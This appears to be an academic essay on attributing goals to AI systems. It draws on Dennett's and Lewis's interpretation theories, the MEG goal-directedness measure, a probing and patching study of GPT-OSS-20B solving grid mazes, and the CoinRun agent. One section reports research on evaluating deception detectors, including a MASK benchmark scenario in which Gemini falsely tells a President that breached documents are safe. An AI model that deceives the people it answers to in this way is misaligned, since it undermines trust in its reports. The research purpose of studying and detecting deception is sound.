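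Dennett accepts that two interpretations might be about equally good and better than any others, in which case there would be no further fact about which was correct. He thinks this hardly ever matters for people, because we have so many connections with the world. Little ties a thermostat's states to heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit far fewer other roles. Making a network bigger doesn't have this effect by itself. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations of their XOR networks as the layers got wider, but the networks' connections with the world stayed as limited as before.

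In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson set a similar problem about speech, in which the interpreter must work out the speaker's beliefs and the meaning of the words together, knowing neither in advance. For a network, the equivalent of Lewis's evidence would include its activations and its training, which might favour one account over another that predicts the same behaviour. Even with this evidence, several accounts may fit equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out Quine's arguments that meaning and reference are indeterminate.

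Lewis limits the candidates with two principles. Under *Charity*, the interpreter gives Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place. Under *Rationalization*, the interpreter chooses beliefs and desires that make his behaviour rational. Together they count against the explanation that a person wants to lose money and plans backwards. For Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer has to add such normative assumptions to the evidence, and could presumably add the wrong ones. For an interpretationist, these assumptions are part of what having a goal means, so there is no further fact about the goal for the observer to get wrong.

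*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that any behaviour trivially confirms the two principles. If Karl walks into a wall, we can say he wanted to. Charity seems to rule this out, since we wouldn't want to walk into a wall in his place, but it helps much less with a language model, because we can hardly imagine ourselves in its place. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had posed the problem too individualistically, and he also considered others of Karl's kind. It isn't obvious what a network's kind would be. It might be all networks with the same architecture, or only those with the same training.

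### Goals as states inside the system

According to *AI Wellbeing*, most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism, the view that beliefs and desires depend on what is inside the head. Perhaps the strongest argument for it is that a system can behave as if it had a goal for entirely the wrong reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine storing a language model's answers to a very large set of questions in a lookup table. The table gives the same answers as the model, including the deceptive ones, but it only retrieves them, so it is hard to believe that it is trying to deceive anyone.

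An interpretationist can reply that the table fails as soon as someone asks a new question. Covering every 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. Dennett regards this kind of combinatorial explosion as a good reason to expect that brains use some compact system of representation, perhaps like a language. But he treats that as a hypothesis about how brains produce their behavior, not as part of what he means by having a belief.

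Smith and colleagues also describe a case that seems to count against realism. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often make discovered attacks, in which moving one piece unblocks an attack by another. An opponent can benefit from expecting these attacks even if no part of the program represents them. The example shows that a useful description of behaviour need not match an internal state. A realist can accept this and reply that the program's goal is to win, not to make discovered attacks, and that the program does contain a state for that goal, namely the score it gives to each position.

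Dennett's main reply to realists is that finding an internal representation only gives us something else to interpret. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he recalls umpiring a baseball game and signalling "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". He could not say which he had meant, and a brain scan that found both intentions in the appropriate places would not have settled it.

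A realist would want to know which of the two states was controlling the decision and which was a slip. This is reasonable, but it brings the two sides closer together, because Dennett also holds that an internal state is a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. Both sides can therefore use experiments that change a network's activations, the realist to learn what the goal is and the interpretationist to learn what the network would do in cases nobody has tried. They still disagree about whether a system has a goal if it behaves as if it did in every possible case but has no state that represents the goal.

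It is unclear how much of a realist Dennett was. In *True Believers*, he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. But *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, by Fodor and Lepore, quotes a later passage in which he describes an emerging consensus that beliefs and desires don't strictly exist, but that we can't do without talking about them.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

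MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a given utility function, which works like a reward function. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese placed at random on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

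To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfectly competent, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which is the maximum-entropy idea from IRL. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's choices, and compare its predictions with random guesses:

MEG = E[log p(choice)] − log(1/k)

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, p is the probability that the chosen policy gives to what the mouse does, E is the average over the mouse's choices, and k is the number of options. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts it also does so 80% of the time. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores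 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

Doubling every utility or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the signs also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. This would label the fleeing mouse as avoiding cheese, but only because we chose to treat systems as pursuing their goals competently.

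The mouse example can also reproduce the coin problem. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right. The mouse scores 0.69 both for getting cheese and for being on the right. If we put the cheese on a random side and the mouse still always goes right, its score for being on the right stays at 0.69. Its score for getting cheese falls to 0, because it now gets the cheese only half the time, as a mouse moving at random would. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the situations in which they observe the system. They suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

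The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse wants to be full, and its choices affect how full it is only by determining whether it gets cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its score for cheese must then be at least as high as its score for being full. This holds whenever the means screens off the end, meaning that once you know whether the means was achieved, you learn nothing more about the end from the agent's choices. A goal about next week therefore looks like a goal about tomorrow, which helps with detecting long-term goals early but doesn't show which of the two the agent cares about.

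Researchers must also choose which variables the goal could be about. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it can always be described as wanting to do exactly what it does. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. If they leave out the variable that matters, the score may be misleadingly low.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

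Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their objections is that an agent can seem to pursue a goal it cannot affect. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random seems to be pursuing cheese as well as possible.

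MacDermott and colleagues had already addressed this case by proving that a system always scores 0 for anything it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is true only in the sense that no behaviour is evidence of wanting cheese.

They offer a trickier example in which the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result may depend on how we formalise the situation. If the utility depends only on falling into the hole, the score is again 0, because every policy has the same expected utility and the most random of them is a coin toss. The objection still shows a limit of the score, since a mouse that loves cheese also scores 0 where there is no cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves point out that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness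 isn't evidence that it is absent.

The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy the mouse. We can always add another condition to a goal and get a different goal that fits the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their scores depend on which variables we choose and how finely we divide them, and they have no rule for choosing.

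In one of their experiments, they enlarged the region that earned a reward in a small grid with a cliff. The optimal agent's score for reaching that region fell, since many policies now did well. The score stayed higher when they searched over all utility functions of the agent's position. The agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better. The search therefore assigned the agent a narrower goal than the one its policy was built to achieve.

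Still, a goal can be definite in outline even if its details are vague. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, but they certainly don't believe it is at the office. Similarly, perhaps nothing settles whether a mouse wants cheese or protein, but an experiment can still show that it wants food and isn't just trying to turn right.

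Rajcic and Søgaard also question how to interpret *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations or weights. Two networks may pursue the same goal through quite different internal states, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside the network. A mouse might be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, just as an astronaut flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus even if she doesn't know it.

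To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, although they allow that the classifiers might be at fault. This is weak evidence, because very different weights can compute the same function, so it is particularly hard to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Running each network on a few examples would presumably have revealed its task.

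This objection doesn't apply to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because it doesn't use probes. The measure is more vulnerable to a problem that arises when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and calculations that account for this quickly become unmanageable. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their calculations may be intractable in complex settings, but each of their examples contains only one agent.

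For Rajcic and Søgaard, a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model we chose for it, not a property of the system. Dennett would agree that we are free to choose whether to treat something as an agent, but he insists that how well this predicts its behaviour is a perfectly objective matter. That seems right once we have fixed the utility function and the situations, since nobody's opinion then affects the mouse's score of 0.19. But sceptics can still object that nothing about the mouse determines which utility function and situations we should choose.

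That seems right once we have fixed the utility function and the situations, since nobody's opinion then affects the mouse's score of 0.19. But the sceptics can still object that nothing about the mouse determines which utility function and situations to fix.

### A language model looking for a square

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of a goal in both a model's behaviour and its activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes.

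The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. To check whether it merely favoured certain layouts, the researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the starting square with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. A model relying on a simple habit, such as moving right, would have failed this test.

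Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Non-optimal moves were rare, and some would have gone towards the key by accident. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

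Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from games that keys are worth having. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work and told the model to fetch the key if a door blocked its path. These instructions could have drawn the model's attention to the key even in grids without a door.

The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer got about 70% of squares right, while a linear probe got only 39% on the 11 × 11 grids. The better probe nearly always marked the goal's true square as a goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares too. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest grids. The accuracy of these decoded maps fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move.

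Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. From activations before the model's reasoning, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time and all of the next five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guesses. From activations after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5% of the time. But random guesses are easy to beat, since a sensible route rarely doubles back on itself.

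#### Does the model use the decoded map?

If the model plans with something like the decoded map, its mistakes should look reasonable on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of this agreement must be luck. In an open area, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square, so a random mistake would often happen to lead toward a wrongly placed goal. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that picking a single best square for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did,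 but this also makes the test easier to pass.

Activation patching gives more direct evidence. The researchers moved the goal or the agent so that the best move changed, then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer.

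We learn little about the map from the successful patches. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer may copy the other answer. The failed patches don't prove that the model doesn't use the map, because the unpatched layers still carried information about the original grid. So the probes show that the activations contain information about where the goal is, but nobody has shown that the model uses that information in the form the probes decode.

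Representing the location of a square is also different from having the goal of reaching it. The prompt marked the goal square with a G and told the model to reach it in as few steps as possible, but a model told to avoid G would also need to represent its location. The researchers could repeat the experiment with that instruction and look for a state that differs between the two instructions. If swapping that state reversed the model's moves, it would be a much better candidate for a goal than the map is. Even then, it would be a goal the user assigned, and auditors mostly worry about goals that nobody assigned.

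### Beliefs and goals together

Arghal and colleagues could treat a wrong move as a sign of a wrong belief because they knew what the model was supposed to want. An auditor often knows neither what a model wants nor what it believes. Smith and colleagues describe desires, beliefs and actions as three parts of one explanation, in which any two help us work out the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, since most animals want food, safety and mates, but with language models we see only the actions.

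Suppose a coin lies off an agent's route and fetching it lowers the agent's utility by 1. The agent values a real coin at v and believes this one is real with probability p, so it fetches the coin if pv is greater than 1. An agent with p = 1 and v = 0.5 will leave the coin, and so will one with p = 0.05 and v = 10, because pv is 0.5 for both. By varying the utility lost in fetching the coin, we could measure pv but not p or v separately. To learn that the second agent values real coins highly, we would have to convince it that a coin was real.

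Deception raises the same problem, because a deceiver must want somebody to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Smith and colleagues argue that we can't properly test a deception detector without examples we know to be deceptive, and that we mostly lack them. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for testing honesty, casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, Gemini says they are.

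This answer would count as dishonest under MASK. But Gemini also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its voice steady, as if writing a scene. We would expect the same words whether Gemini was lying, because it believed the situation was real and wanted to mislead the President, or doing as asked, because it believed the user wanted fiction.

Asking a model what it believes is of limited help. Larger and newer models mostly judged the MASK prompts implausible as real instructions, but the question itself might have made them doubt the prompts. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. They think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which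 case its false answers about itself were honest.

The grader gap also depends on the model's beliefs, because the invented documents have to change them. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume the documents succeed, and have to check a belief instilled by training as they would any other.

Inference is still possible because one pair of beliefs and desires has to account for many situations, and each new situation can rule some pairs out. If the agent that ignored the coin eagerly collects coins in a level where it has seen that they are real, v is probably high. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying models that can act as well as talk, because a model's actions may contradict its stated beliefs. If a model calls a file harmless but refuses to open it, both the statement and the refusal are evidence.

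### Four tests of a claim about a goal

The disagreements above suggest four things to check before accepting that a model has a goal, whichever view of goals one prefers.

- **Prediction.** The goal predicts what the model does in cases that played no part in choosing it. This rules out accounts like the one about the lectern.
- **Representation.** Some state inside the model varies with the outcome in question. A chess program can make discovered attacks predictably without any such state.
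- **Use.** Changing that state changes the model's actions in the way the goal implies. The decoded maps of GPT-OSS-20B have not passed this test.
- **End or means.** The model still pursues the outcome when it no longer leads to anything else, and the model knows this.

A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others. GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key when it needed to open a door, so "it wants the key" predicted its behaviour in those grids perfectly. Without the door, it usually left the key alone, so the key was mostly a means. When it still took the key, it may have valued the key slightly for its own sake, acted out of habit, or failed to notice that there was no door. So when a model stops pursuing something that has become useless, that is evidence that it was a means, but when the model keeps pursuing it, that is weaker evidence that it was an end.

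Interpretationists can rely on the tests for prediction and for ends, and treat representation and use as clues to what the model will do in untested cases. Realists also need representation and use, because without them the model may have no goal. A sceptic could accept the results of all four tests as facts about the model but deny that they establish one correct description of its goal.

The table applies the tests to the CoinRun agent.

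| Test | "Get the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Fails: the agent generally runs past a moved coin | Passes so far, including in levels with a permeable end wall |
| Representation | No sign of it in the critic's estimates | Unknown |
| Use | Nothing found to test | Unknown |
| End or means | Does not arise | Probably not a means to coins that it can recognise |

Attributing the goal "go right" to the agent predicts more of its behaviour than attributing a habit of pressing one button, because the agent also jumps over obstacles and avoids lava. A better test would be a level in which it had to go left for a while to get round a barrier. An agent that represents being further right as an outcome, and can plan, should turn back, whereas one with only a tendency to move right would keep running into the barrier. Failure would not settle whether the agent has the goal, because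 it might have the goal but be unable to plan a detour.

The critic's estimates peaked just before the end wall, so they seem to represent something about the end of the level. But only the actor chooses the moves, so changing the critic's final estimate during play would not change the agent's behaviour, and that estimate fails the test for use. However, the critic and the actor may draw on the same earlier activations. Researchers could make an interchange intervention on those activations, replacing them in the middle of a level with activations recorded near the wall, to see whether the agent acts as if it had reached the wall.

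If the agent went right only to reach a coin, it should change direction when it sees the coin somewhere else. It generally doesn't, but this is evidence against a coin goal only if the agent recognises the coin. An agent that wanted coins, but had learned to recognise them only next to a wall, would also run past one in the open. The critic's value estimates don't respond to the coin, which fits both this agent and one that doesn't want coins. Putting a coin beside a short stretch of wall, away from the direct route, could help to tell them apart.
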